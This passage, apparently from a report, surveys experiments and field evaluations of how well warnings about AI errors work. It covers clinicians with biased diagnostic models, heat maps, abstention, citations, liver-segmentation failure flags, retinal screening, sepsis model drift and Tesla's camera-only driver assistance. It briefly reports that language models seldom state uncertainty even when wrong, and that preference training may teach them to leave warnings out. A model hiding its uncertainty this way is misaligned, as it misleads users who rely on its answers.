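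## Experiments on whether people act on the warnings

When a monitor flags a wrong answer, the flag prevents harm only if someone sees it, understands it and changes a decision because of it. Researchers test these steps by giving people a task and an AI's answers, with or without some cue, and counting how often they accept the wrong ones. Researchers call accepting a machine's wrong answers too readily over-reliance, or automation bias.

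### A fault on display

In 2023, the medical journal JAMA published a trial by Sarah Jabbour, Michael Sjoding, Jenna Wiens and colleagues. They recruited 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. Participants read short descriptions of patients in respiratory failure, with symptoms, test results and a chest X-ray. For each patient, they judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease each were to be a cause.

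The Hospitalist reports that participants saw the first two vignettes without AI and the next six with AI predictions. Three of those predictions came from a reasonably accurate model and three from a deliberately biased one, such as a model that rated pneumonia likely in any patient aged 80 or over. About half of the participants, chosen at random, also saw heat maps. University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* shows a heat map from a model that the researchers had trained to predict age but presented as a predictor of pneumonia. The patient did not have pneumonia, and the map highlighted the collar bones, chest bones and vertebrae, where low bone density is a sign of age.

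Without AI, the clinicians' diagnoses were 73.0% accurate. The table shows how far each kind of help moved that figure, in percentage points.

| Model | Prediction only | Prediction and heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonably accurate | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Deliberately biased | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The heat maps recovered about 2 of the 11 points lost to the biased models, a difference that could be due to chance. The 95% confidence interval runs from a further loss of 2.7 points to a recovery of 7.2, so the trial does not rule out a useful benefit. But even at the top of that range, clinicians would have done better without AI. Most of the loss without heat maps came from clinicians diagnosing conditions the patients did not have.

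This is the clearest test of whether people use a warning, because the warning was good. In many of the planted-fault tests, heat maps looked much the same for sound and faulty models, so they gave readers little help in telling the two apart. Here the maps showed the fault by highlighting the collar bone, which any clinician knows is not where pneumonia occurs. Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the team considered the maps obvious and expected participants to notice that the model was not working properly.

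The trial does not show whether clinicians ignored the heat maps, misunderstood them, or noticed the problem and followed the prediction anyway. *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour* measured attention directly. Intensive-care physicians assessed six simulated patients with sepsis, using a mannequin, and received AI recommendations that were sometimes unsafe. The physicians paid no more attention to the explanations when the advice was unsafe than when it was safe, according to *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a review of 51 studies by Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026).

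### When the AI withholds its answer

An abstention should be easier to use than a heat map, since it needs no interpretation. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 259 clinicians and the same three conditions. Each clinician treated three patients without AI and then six with it. One group saw every prediction. For the other, the system withheld its wrong predictions and displayed a message saying that it deferred to the clinician.

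The researchers used the correct diagnoses to withhold every wrong prediction, and also withheld a few correct ones so that the system would not be perfect. About 89% of the withheld predictions were wrong. Real systems abstain far less accurately, so this was close to a best case. The table covers only the predictions that the system withheld or would have withheld.

| | No AI | Prediction shown | Prediction withheld |
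|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Treated without needing it | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Needed treatment but missed it | 31% | 41% | 42% |

When the AI abstained, it prevented the extra unnecessary treatments but not the extra missed treatments. Clinicians may have missed treatments because they took silence about a condition as a sign that the patient didn't have it. They had all ticked a box beforehand to confirm that the AI "may or may not believe the patient has the condition", but they may not have kept this in mind. Jabbour and colleagues also suggest that the predictions still on the screen made other conditions come to mind more easily.

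This result undermines a common way of calculating the benefit of abstention, which assumes that people will be as accurate on the cases a system hands over as they are without AI. The earlier calculation for the invented hospital, in which a radiologist rereads 300 flagged films, implicitly relies on the same assumption. If the handover changes how people judge those cases, coverage and selective risk do not describe the errors that the person and the system make together.

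The fall in overall accuracy from 62% to 55% was not statistically significant, though the rise in missed treatments was. Clinicians always did the cases without AI first, so tiredness may explain some of that rise. Missed treatments rose by 13 percentage points among clinicians who had never used a decision-support tool and by only 2 among those who had. That could mean people learn to handle abstentions, but the experienced group was also older and included a larger share of physicians.

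### Heat maps, percentages and written reasoning

Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, used a model that made its own mistakes. It had performed well in the laboratory but was right on only 12 of the 21 arm and hand examinations in the study. The participants, 40 radiographers and 54 students, looked for injuries and other abnormalities in three examinations each. They judged each X-ray first without AI feedback and then with a heat map, and finally judged the whole examination after seeing the AI's diagnosis and its percentage confidence.

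| AI's diagnosis | Accuracy with no AI | After heat map | After diagnosis and confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 49.2% | 49.2% | 62.6% |
| Wrong | 62.3% | 58.8% | 57.5% |

The heat maps did not help people recognize the wrong diagnoses. Seeing the AI's diagnosis moved people towards its answer whether it was right or wrong, although only the gain in accuracy when it was right was statistically significant. Students were more easily swayed than radiographers. When the AI was wrong, accuracy fell by 9.6 percentage points for students and 4.3 for radiographers. In one examination the model missed an abnormality but reported 99.3% confidence, which made its wrong answer look stronger.

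Before seeing any AI output, participants did better on the examinations that the AI got wrong than on those it got right. They therefore had knowledge that could have corrected the AI, but they set some of it aside after seeing the AI's output. Their average trust in the AI fell by 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 5 during the study, but this did not protect them from its errors. The comparison between the two kinds of feedback is rough, because people judged single images with the heat map and whole examinations with the stated diagnosis. Many also viewed the X-rays on a phone.

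Ud Din and colleagues describe a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans under three conditions in turn. Their accuracy was 82.5% when they worked alone, 87.7% with an AI's prediction, and 88.5% with the prediction and a SmoothGrad heat map. Only the gain from the prediction was statistically significant. Of the decisions the neurosurgeons changed because of the explanation, 31% were changed for the worse or were otherwise incorrect. In a separate experiment with 92 radiologists and 2,760 decisions, heat maps did not reduce over-reliance on wrong suggestions, even with numerical details added. The researchers had designed those explanations by hand, so poor attribution methods cannot be the only cause.

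Written reasoning has produced better results overall. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026), 101 US radiologists diagnosed 20 cases from text and scans. The researchers randomly assigned them to work alone or with one of three kinds of output from GPT-4. Step-by-step reasoning raised accuracy by 12.2 percentage points over working alone. A diagnosis with little or no explanation raised it by 5.0 points and a list of five possible diagnoses by 2.5, but neither gain was statistically significant.

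Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helps physicians identify and correct the model's errors, but their figures on wrong diagnoses offer little support for this. The table shows how often radiologists gave the same diagnosis as GPT-4 when GPT-4's was wrong, counting only the first entry for the list.

| Output from GPT-4 | GPT-4's accuracy | Agreement when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
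| Diagnosis, little or no explanation | 75% | 25.0–30.6% |
| List of five diagnoses | 65% | 63.3–80.0% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 30.4% |

The ranges depend on whether the explanation was correct. Radiologists who saw the reasoning rejected wrong diagnoses much more often than those who saw the list, but no more often than those who saw hardly any explanation. Part of the benefit of reasoning came from better advice, since GPT-4 was right more often when it reasoned step by step. Reasoning had no significant advantage when the researchers kept only the cases on which all three formats were equally right or wrong, but it did have one when they analyzed all cases and adjusted for correctness. The figures on errors are also uncertain, because GPT-4 was wrong on only four cases with reasoning, and the formats did not fail on all the same cases.

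Flawed reasoning did not seem to make radiologists suspicious either. When GPT-4 reached the right diagnosis by faulty reasoning, they agreed with it 94.0% of the time, compared with 90.8% when the reasoning was sound. Some would have reached that diagnosis anyway, so the comparison does not show that they accepted the reasoning.

### Citations and stated uncertainty

A warning can make people doubt wrong answers in particular, or it can make them doubt everything. Suppose an AI answers yes-or-no questions and is right on a share q of them. People agree with its right answers at a rate a and with its wrong answers at a rate b. Their own accuracy is then

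A = qa + (1 − q)(1 − b)

If a warning lowers agreement with right and wrong answers by the same amount d, people's accuracy changes by (1 − 2q)d, where q is the AI's accuracy. With an AI that is right 90% of the time, a 10-point drop in agreement across all answers lowers people's accuracy by 8 points. To help in that case, the warning must reduce agreement with wrong answers more than nine times as much as agreement with right ones. General distrust helps only where the AI is usually wrong, as it may be inside a blind spot, but people seldom know when they are in one.

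*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) measured both rates. In the study, 308 people saw eight hard factual questions with answers from a fictional model called Theta, which was right half the time. Each answer came with an explanation, links to sources, both, or neither.

| Theta's response | Agreement when right | Agreement when wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% |
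| With explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| With sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| With both | 79.9% | 76.9% |

Explanations made people agree more with both right and wrong answers. Sources raised agreement with right answers and lowered it with wrong ones, as a warning should. Even so, people who saw an answer with sources but no explanation were right only about 53% of the time, up from 45% with the answer alone. Most people in a pilot test had got these questions wrong, so accuracy would probably be higher on ordinary questions.

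The sources in that experiment were real and relevant, but people clicked on them only about a quarter of the time. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) attached up to five citations to a chatbot's answers and found that trust rose even when the citations were random. People who checked the citations trusted the answers less. Checking may have exposed the random ones, but people who already had doubts may also have been more likely to check.

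In a larger experiment, Li and Aral (2025, *Human Trust in AI Search*) showed 4,927 people in the United States AI-generated search results on topics such as vaccines and gun control. References raised trust about as much when they were invented or broken as when they were valid. A reader who doesn't open a citation can't tell whether it is valid, so the presence of a link is weak evidence that the answer is right.

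Li and Aral also tested highlighting passages in orange where the model had low confidence and green where it had high confidence. Trust fell when people saw orange alone, and fell less when they saw both colours. Li and Aral conclude that displaying confidence lowers trust whether the confidence is high or low, but no group saw green alone, so the experiment cannot isolate the effect of displaying high confidence. It also measured trust in the whole response, not whether people rejected false statements. People who saw the highlighting spent less time evaluating the results, which is discouraging because a warning should make them look more carefully.

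Warnings in plain words may work better than colours. In *I'm Not Sure, But…*, an experiment with 404 people, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) report that expressions of uncertainty, particularly in the first person, reduced over-reliance and made people's answers to medical questions more accurate. However, in *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) found that people relied heavily on a model's answers whether or not it marked them as certain.

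Such phrases can help only if they accompany the wrong answers. Zhou and colleagues found that language models seldom expressed uncertainty, even when wrong. When the models were prompted to state their confidence, an average of 47% of their confident answers were wrong. Developers often train models on people's preferences between pairs of answers, and the researchers found that these people were biased against text that expressed uncertainty. This training could therefore teach a model to leave out the warning.

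### Warnings that helped

Most studies of AI explanations do not test whether the explanations help people reject wrong answers. Of the 51 studies that Ud Din and colleagues reviewed, 33 explicitly measured trust, and 24 of those found that explanations increased it. Only six explicitly tested safety, for instance by including cases that the AI got wrong. Two of the six found a benefit, two found harm, one had mixed results and one found no effect.

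The two successful designs changed how clinicians made the decision. One, which its designers called "judicial", presented evidence for and against a diagnosis and improved the accuracy of ten clinicians. The other showed 16 clinicians similar past cases instead of a heat map and raised their accuracy from 78.8% to 80.9%. Ud Din and colleagues suggest that such methods work because clinicians have to compare alternatives, whereas they can look at a highlighted region passively.

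Contradictions can prompt the same kind of comparison. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One put more than two thirds of South Americans in Brazil, but listed populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. Participants were more accurate when an explanation contradicted itself. The researchers had not added these contradictions deliberately, so the three questions may have differed from the other nine in other ways. In a preliminary study with 16 people, participants gave the right answer 11 times after ChatGPT had given a wrong one, and in seven of those cases they had checked sources.

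These cues gave people evidence about the question, such as a population figure or a similar patient, that they could compare with the AI's answer. But a heat map of the collar bones is evidence about the model, so a clinician must then discount the model's prediction and make the diagnosis without it. Telling people what kind of fault to look for may also help, as it did for some participants in the 200-person study of dog-breed classifiers.

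### Vignettes, small samples and frequent errors

Nearly all these experiments used short tasks on a screen, and participants knew they were in a study. A clinician with a real patient has more reason to be careful, but may also be interrupted or short of time. Vignette experiments can't show which of these differences matters more. The experiments also always displayed the cue, whereas in some crashes driver-assistance systems gave drivers no warning.

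Errors were far more common than they would be in a good product. Theta was wrong half the time, and Rainey and colleagues' model was wrong on nine of 21 examinations. Someone who has seen a system succeed hundreds of times may be less alert to its next mistake than a participant who is new to it. By contrast, *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* tested explanations only with correct advice, so its favourable result does not show whether explanations help people resist errors.

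Many of the clinical studies are also small. The studies reviewed by Ud Din and colleagues had a median of ten clinicians, and the reviewers rated about 60% of the studies as having a high risk of bias. The evidence for the judicial format and for similar past cases comes from a total of 26 clinicians. None of the reviewed studies followed clinicians over time to see whether they learned to use the explanations or stopped paying attention to them.

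## Field evaluations in hospitals and screening clinics

Field evaluations test systems that hospitals and clinics already use, on patients who came for care, so a cue has to distinguish a few failures from many correct outputs. In some of the experiments on whether people act on warnings, the AI was wrong half the time, an error rate no hospital would accept.

### Liver outlines at a cancer centre

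In *A Real-World Evaluation of Failure Detection for Liver CT Segmentation*, Bennett, Woodland and colleagues (2026) studied a model that outlines the liver on CT scans at the MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston. Doctors use such outlines to measure the liver and plan surgery. The researchers tested six warning scores on scans from 400 of the centre's own patients and 100 patients scanned at 69 other sites in seven countries. Three readers rated each outline, which counted as a failure if at least two thought it needed changes on 10% or more of the liver's slices. The model failed on 13 of the centre's own scans and 5 of those from other sites. In the most common failure, it left out part of an enlarged left lobe.

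Three of the scores (MSP, energy and temperature scaling) come directly from the model's output. Temperature scaling softens the probabilities before taking the largest. The other three scores measure disagreement among the five networks that make up the deployed model. Each network was trained on a different selection of the training scans, and their predictions are combined into one outline. Ensembling compares the networks' probabilities at each point in the scan, while the remaining two scores compare their finished outlines.

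The simpler of these two uses the Dice similarity coefficient (DSC), which measures how much two outlines A and B overlap:

DSC = 2|A ∩ B| / (|A| + |B|)

It is 1 for identical outlines and 0 for outlines that do not overlap. Five networks make ten pairs, and the warning score is 1 minus the average DSC of those pairs. Bennett and colleagues introduced a version that compares the surfaces of the outlines instead of their volumes:

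surface DSC = (surface points within 2 mm of the other surface) / (all points on both surfaces)

The warning score is again 1 minus the average over the ten pairs. A score above 0.0033 triggered the flag.

The surface version is more sensitive, as an invented case shows. Suppose one network leaves a 30 ml tip off a 1,500 ml liver and the other four include it. Four of the ten pairs then disagree, but each has a DSC of 0.99 because the tip is small. The score over all ten pairs is 0.004, below the team's threshold of 0.0068 for ordinary DSC. But if the missing tip puts 3% of the surface points more than 2 mm apart, the surface score is 0.012, well above its threshold.

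| Score | Internal sensitivity | Internal specificity | Internal AUROC | External sensitivity | External specificity | External AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.54 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.40 | 0.52 | 0.60 |
| Energy | 0.31 | 0.85 | 0.55 | 0.00 | 0.60 | 0.37 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.15 | 0.96 | 0.56 | 0.20 | 0.83 | 0.47 |
| Ensembling | 0.77 | 0.63 | 0.78 | 1.00 | 0.54 | 0.97 |
| Pairwise DSC | 0.85 | 0.77 | 0.91 | 1.00 | 0.76 | 1.00 |
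| Pairwise surface DSC | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.77 | 1.00 |

The surface score caught all 18 failures, while MSP caught 7 of the 13 internal ones and 2 of the 5 external ones. In the ImageNet tests, plain confidence had been better than the OOD scores at finding errors. It may do worse here because a single confidence score summarizes millions of points, most of them clearly inside or outside the liver. In one scan of a patient with extensive metastases, a point-by-point map of MSP showed uncertainty in the areas the model had missed.

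Eighteen failures are too few to establish that the surface score misses nothing. A score that catches only 85% of failures would still catch 18 in a row about 5% of the time. The paper's confidence interval for sensitivity runs from 100% to 100% only because the method resamples the same scans, in which the score missed no failures. The score would also be zero if all five networks left out the same part of the liver.

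Some evidence suggests that the score does miss failures. The team set the thresholds on another 400 patients, 52 of whom had failed outlines. For these patients, the surface score's sensitivity and specificity summed to 1.64, compared with 1.88 on the internal test, even though the team had chosen the threshold to maximize that sum. If specificity was also 0.88 here, the flag missed about a quarter of the failures. A single radiologist labelled these scans and may have counted many borderline outlines as failures. On the test scans, the same radiologist put the failure rate at 10% for internal patients and 12% for external ones, far above the majority's 3% and 5%. Some of the flag's false alarms may therefore be outlines that this radiologist would have rejected.

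Even with perfect sensitivity, most of the flags were false alarms. A specificity of 0.88 means that about 46 of the 387 good internal outlines were flagged along with the 13 bad ones, so 22% of flags were correct. The flags are still useful, since someone who checked 59 scans at random would expect to find only two failures. But the share of correct flags would fall as the model improved. At a failure rate of 0.5%, 1,000 scans would contain 5 failures and produce about 119 false alarms, so only 4% of flags would be correct.

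A better model would also make the threshold harder to set, because failures would be rarer. Bennett and colleagues needed a radiologist to review 400 outlines to get 52 labelled failures, and at a failure rate of 0.5%, getting that many would take about 10,400 outlines. Bennett and colleagues warn that an updated model may need a new threshold, which would mean finding failures again. The threshold also transferred imperfectly between hospitals. Readers rated the internal and external outlines almost equally, but the false-alarm rate was 12% for internal outlines and 23% for external ones.

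### Eye photographs that a system declines to read

Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the blood vessels of the retina that can cause blindness if doctors do not find it early. Screening clinics photograph the retina, and AI systems grade the photographs. Many of these systems reject photographs that are too dark, blurred or incomplete to grade. This is a form of abstention based on the quality of the photograph, not on uncertainty about the grade.

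A screening system can fail to reject images that are too poor to grade. Duggal, Chauhan and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Evaluation of AI-Driven Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Public Health Settings*, tested one at a community health centre in the Moga district of Punjab, India. An optometrist photographed 686 eyes without drops to widen the pupils, and the system accepted 682. Human graders judged 50 eyes unreadable, but the system had flagged only four of these (8%) and graded the other 46. Of the 50 unreadable eyes, 21 had a cataract, which clouds the lens, and the system flagged none of these. If a cataract hides the retina, a result of "no retinopathy" doesn't show that the eye is healthy.

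Some of the paper's summary figures conflict with its counts. It reports a κ of 0.69 for agreement between the system and the graders on image quality, but the counts give about 0.14. It also reports a sensitivity of 99.6% and a specificity of 64.7% for retinopathy, although the system found the disease in 124 eyes and the graders found it in 189. The counts would fit if the two percentages were swapped, in which case the system missed about a third of the affected eyes.

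Other systems reject images far more often. *Barriers and Enablers Influencing the Implementation of Artificial Intelligence for Diabetic Retinopathy* (Tran, Estevez and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 18 studies, and in three of them the share of ungradable images ranged from 3% to 24%. In a fourth, set in a German general practice, the system rejected 36% of images and an ophthalmologist rejected 16%, so the ophthalmologist could read more than half of the images the system rejected. Rejection can also be more common for older patients. In a US primary care clinic, 94% of images were gradable for patients under 70 and 85% for older patients.

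Google's early trial in Thailand is the best-known example of how rejecting images affects patients. According to MIT Technology Review's *Google’s medical AI was super accurate in a lab*, the country had about 200 retinal specialists for 4.5 million patients. Nurses sent photographs to a specialist elsewhere and could wait up to 10 weeks for a reading, while Google's system could in principle give a result in less than 10 minutes. For *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (2020), Beede, Baylor and colleagues observed and interviewed nurses at 11 clinics. They found that the system's quality threshold conflicted with the image quality nurses could realistically achieve.

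Nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light, and the system rejected more than a fifth of the images. Patients with rejected images then had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, which was hard for those who had no car or could not easily take time off work. Nurses believed some of these patients had healthy eyes, and sometimes wasted time retaking or editing images. Beede (2020), in *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*, describes how the team changed the protocol in response, so that eye specialists would first review the rejected images alongside the patient's records and refer only the patients who needed it.

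*Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues, 2022) reports results for 7,651 patients at nine Thai sites. The system caught 91.4% of vision-threatening disease, compared with 84.8% for specialists who reread the images, so poor diagnosis was not the main problem. The screening programme referred 31.5% of all patients, for disease, unreadable images or poor eyesight. Tran and colleagues report that specialists who reviewed 602 of the referred images thought only 64% warranted referral. A second panel reviewed 409 images and put the figure at 58%.

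A referral protects a patient only if the patient can follow it. In Moga, the researchers recorded only 9 of 64 referred patients as following their referral, and 5 of those 9 went to a facility with no eye care. The most common reason for not going was the harvest. Taking better photographs may help more than getting better at rejecting poor ones. Duggal and colleagues say that uncontrolled lighting and power problems made 26% of images ungradable, and that darkrooms, sturdier equipment and other changes raised the gradable share to 95.6%.

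#### What to do with the patients a system cannot read

The accuracy of a system that abstains depends heavily on how researchers count the patients it leaves out. In *Customizing AI‐based screening with real‐world data*, Poschkamp, Kantz and colleagues (2025) compared two products on the same 1,716 patients at a German diabetes centre, again without widening their pupils. IDx-DR rejected 438 patients because of image quality and could not process another 133 whose images were missing or incomplete. RetCAD had no images for 98 patients, and it marked images from 120 others as poor but still scored them.

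RetCAD rates severity from 0 to 5, and its maker classes scores of 2 and above as moderate disease. The researchers also tried referring everyone who scored above 0.1. The table gives sensitivity for retinopathy worse than mild, and its last two rows apply if the clinic refers every patient without a result.

| | IDx-DR | RetCAD | RetCAD, lower threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients analysed | 1,145 | 1,618 | 1,618 |
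| Sensitivity, analysed patients | 90.2% | 70.4% | 93.6% |
| Sensitivity, all patients | 52.7% | 60.1% | 79.9% |
| Patients referred | 900 | 369 | 766 |
| Severe cases missed | 2 | 13 | 2 |

IDx-DR's sensitivity falls from 90.2% to 52.7% when the patients it did not analyse count as missed. The lower figure would apply to a clinic that sent those patients home. A clinic that referred them all would miss only two severe cases, but it would refer more than half of its patients. *Performance and Clinical Utility of Deep Learning*, a review of systems for a different eye disease, similarly notes that leaving out ungradable images can inflate apparent performance, while treating them as positive raises sensitivity and may lower specificity.

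With the lower threshold, RetCAD missed as few severe cases as IDx-DR and referred 134 fewer patients. This result is somewhat optimistic, because the researchers chose the threshold using the same patients. Still, it suggests that a system can get useful information from photographs that another system would reject. A haemorrhage in a blurred photograph is a reason to refer the patient, even though seeing none would not be reassuring.

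*Improving diabetic retinopathy screening using artificial intelligence* describes a system built by a hospital in Navarra, Spain. It gives general practitioners one score for signs of disease and another for image quality, and they decide whether to refer the patient. In a test on the hospital's own patients, the quality check caught 53% of the eyes that ophthalmologists judged unreadable, but there were only 15 such eyes. In one public collection of photographs, it caught all the unreadable ones but also rejected 38% of the readable ones. In another, it caught 87% of the unreadable ones and rejected 14% of the readable ones.

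The Navarra study followed four practitioners for years, unlike any of the laboratory studies of explanations. The system classed 12.2% of examinations as unreadable in 2019, 20.9% in 2021 and 7% in 2023. In 2021, it proposed referring about 35% of patients, but the practitioners did not refer more people than before. Instead, they looked for disease in pictures they would previously have called unreadable. This spared the specialists extra work, but it meant overriding many of the system's warnings.

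Over the whole period after the system's introduction, the practitioners followed 49% of its referral proposals, with individual rates from 23% to 87%. An ophthalmologist later reread 328 cases from 2020 and 2021 in which a practitioner had seen mild disease and overruled a proposal to refer. The ophthalmologist agreed with the system in 306 (93%). The researchers had picked difficult cases, so this figure does not apply to every overruled proposal. The practitioner who followed proposals least often handled nearly half of the examinations, so even accurate proposals had a limited effect.

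### Faults that no single case reveals

Counting unreadable photographs in Navarra could have revealed that something had changed by 2021, without checking any diagnoses. Such counts are useful because some faults appear only across many cases. If a model gives a patient an 80% risk of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, and the patient stays well, the estimate may still be right, since one in five such patients should stay well. Only the outcomes of many patients can show that 80% was too high.

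In *Validation is not enough*, Kopanitsa (2026) followed four AI systems in one large healthcare organization for 18 to 24 months. System A predicted which inpatients would deteriorate, B predicted sepsis, C supported diagnosis in outpatient clinics, and D used CT and MR images to predict adverse outcomes within 30 days. Nobody retrained the models or changed their thresholds during the study, so any change in performance came from the conditions of use.

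The study measured how well each system ranked patients by risk, using AUROC, and how well its stated risks matched what happened. For the second measure, a statistician fits a line that relates the predicted risk p to the observed risk q:

ln(q/(1 − q)) = a + b ln(p/(1 − p))

Perfect calibration gives an intercept a of 0 and a slope b of 1. A slope below 1 means the predictions are too extreme.

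| System | AUROC before use | First 6 months | Later | Slope before use | First 6 months | Later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.78 | 1.01 | 0.88 | 0.71 |
| B | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.99 | 0.86 | 0.69 |
| C | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.82 | 1.02 | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| D | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.79 | 1.03 | 0.95 | 0.89 |

In its later months, the sepsis system had a calibration slope of 0.69 and an intercept of −0.41. If both figures come from the same fitted line, about 63% of patients with a predicted risk of 80% developed sepsis, as did about 8% of those with a predicted risk of 5%. A ward that acts only when the predicted risk exceeds a fixed threshold would then treat some patients unnecessarily and miss others.

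Kopanitsa concludes that calibration fails before ranking does, so a hospital that monitors only AUROC will notice the problem late. This fits systems A and B, whose calibration slopes clearly dropped in the first six months while their AUROC hardly moved. It does not fit system D, whose AUROC fell by 0.03 in that period while its slope differed from 1 by no more than the margin of error. The two measures also have different scales, so a fall of 0.11 in slope is not necessarily worse than a fall of 0.02 in AUROC.

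#### Signals that arrive before the outcomes

Calibration and AUROC can be measured only after outcomes are confirmed, which took one to three days for system A, up to two weeks for B, up to 30 days for D and two to eight weeks for C. Kopanitsa therefore looked for signals that a hospital can read as soon as a model runs. The main ones were the share of expected inputs that were missing, the delay before data reached the model, and changes in which inputs were available at all.

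Months with more missing inputs tended to have worse calibration in all four systems. A rise of one standard deviation in missing inputs was associated with a fall of 0.21 to 0.42 standard deviations in calibration slope. A change of the same size in patients' demographics was associated with a fall of only 0.03 to 0.06, which is indistinguishable from zero. In systems A and B, the inputs most often missing were recent vital signs, laboratory results still pending when the model ran, and forms staff had not yet filled in. The models were making predictions about similar patients with less information.

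Missing data is a promising cue because it suggests both that a model may be failing and what to repair. But Kopanitsa did not turn it into an alarm, and does not report a threshold, how many declines a hospital would have caught, or how many false alarms there would have been. The study also covered only four systems in one organization, and two quantities that both drift over 18 months can be correlated without one causing the other. However, the pooled analysis allowed for a trend over time, and the association held when Kopanitsa left out any one system.

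The advantage in speed may also be modest. These systems declined over many months, so a hospital that waited a few days or weeks for outcomes would have caught most of the decline if someone was checking. The signals could be more valuable after a sudden fault, such as a broken connection to the laboratory. They are also available for each patient, so a hospital could mark predictions made without recent vital signs. Kopanitsa analysed the signals only by month, which leaves open whether such a mark would identify the incorrect predictions.

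#### The Epic sepsis model

A model can also perform badly at a hospital without having decayed. Hundreds of US hospitals used a sepsis model from Epic, a company that makes electronic health records. *From Algorithm to Bedside* (Abdelqader, Alkhateeb and colleagues, 2026) summarizes an outside evaluation of the model's first version at a large academic centre. The model's AUROC was 0.63, it missed two thirds of patients with sepsis, and it raised alerts on 18% of all hospitalizations. If 70 of every 1,000 patients developed sepsis, the model would alert on 180 patients and catch about 23 of the 70, compared with about 13 if the 180 were chosen at random. About 13% of the model's alerts would be right.

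No single alert could have revealed this, because good models also raise false alarms and miss cases. A good result at one hospital would not have shown that the model worked at another. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that outside evaluations of the first version found AUROCs from 0.47 to 0.83. That version used the same fixed coefficients everywhere, whereas Epic trains the second, released in November 2022, on each hospital's own data, according to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*. Ranking has improved, and *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* found AUROCs of 0.82 to 0.92 across 227,091 hospital stays in four health systems. But results still varied widely between institutions, and staff still had to deal with many alerts,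 few of which were right.

### Why the settings give different answers

The liver flag worked better than the others partly because it measures something close to the failure itself. Readers failed an outline when its edge was in the wrong place, and the score measures whether five networks agree on where the edge is. Image quality is a less direct cue, since a system can misgrade a clear photograph and can often grade a poor one correctly. Missing inputs are even less direct because they describe the data a model receives, not any particular prediction.

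The cost of checking a flag matters as much as its accuracy. A check is worth making if

PPV > cost of a check / cost of a missed failure

where PPV is the positive predictive value. At MD Anderson, where 22% of the surface score's flags were right, checking them pays if a missed failure is at least 4.5 times as costly as a check. At 4%, it would have to be 25 times as costly. A radiologist can meet that condition easily when the check means looking at an outline on a screen. In the Thai clinics, the check at first meant a trip to another clinic, so the same share of correct flags would have been much harder to justify. When the team had specialists review rejected pictures first, the system's flags became no more accurate, but each one cost patients less.

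The settings also differ in how easy it is to check whether a flag was right. A radiologist can see at once that an outline cuts off part of the liver. If a cataract blocks the view into the eye, someone has to examine the patient by other means. With sepsis, the answer takes days, and if an alert leads a doctor to treat a patient early and the patient never becomes seriously ill, the hospital's records may count a useful warning as a false alarm.

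## Crash investigations of driver assistance that should have warned

A driver may have only seconds to respond to a warning, while a radiologist can check a flagged liver outline hours after the scan. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, steers, brakes and accelerates while a driver supervises and takes over when the system cannot handle a situation. Since October 2024, the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), has been investigating whether FSD warns drivers in time when glare, fog or dust obscures its cameras' view.

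According to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), Tesla's cars used both cameras and radar until mid-2021, when the company began switching to cameras alone. With the switch, it introduced a "degradation detection system", software meant to detect when the cameras can't see well enough and alert the driver.

### Judging a camera by its own pictures

FSD relies only on cameras to see the road, so the software has to detect camera problems from the pictures themselves. It can do this if the problem leaves a trace in the picture. Suppose a camera records brightness from 0 to 255, and low sun pushes one patch of the picture to 255. The patch looks the same whether it hides a stopped truck or an empty road. But a large patch of 255s near the horizon is a recognizable sign of glare, so the software can still warn that its view is obscured.

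Fog and dust may be harder to detect in a camera image because they lower contrast gradually. A grey car in thick haze can blend into a grey road, so the image may look like an empty road on a dull day. The software that looks for cars and the software that judges visibility would then both be wrong, because they rely on the same image.

Radar could provide a separate check, much as a second model can, because radio waves pass through fog and dust and sun glare does not affect them. An echo from a spot where the camera shows empty road would indicate that one of the two sensors is wrong, but not which one, and radar also produces misleading echoes. Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla's 'Radar Saves Us' document in FSD crash probe* (2026) quotes private messages in which Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, conceded that cameras with high-resolution radar would be better than cameras alone. Musk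 objected that no such radar existed at the time and that ordinary radar "actually reduces signal/noise". Electrek, which is openly critical of Tesla's decision, replies that high-resolution radar has been widely available for years.

The document in Electrek's headline is an internal one that Tesla gave to NHTSA. The agency considers it relevant to what Tesla understood about the limits of a camera-only system. Its contents are not public. Electrek believes it shows radar catching what cameras miss, but this is a guess from the document's title.

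### Nine crashes

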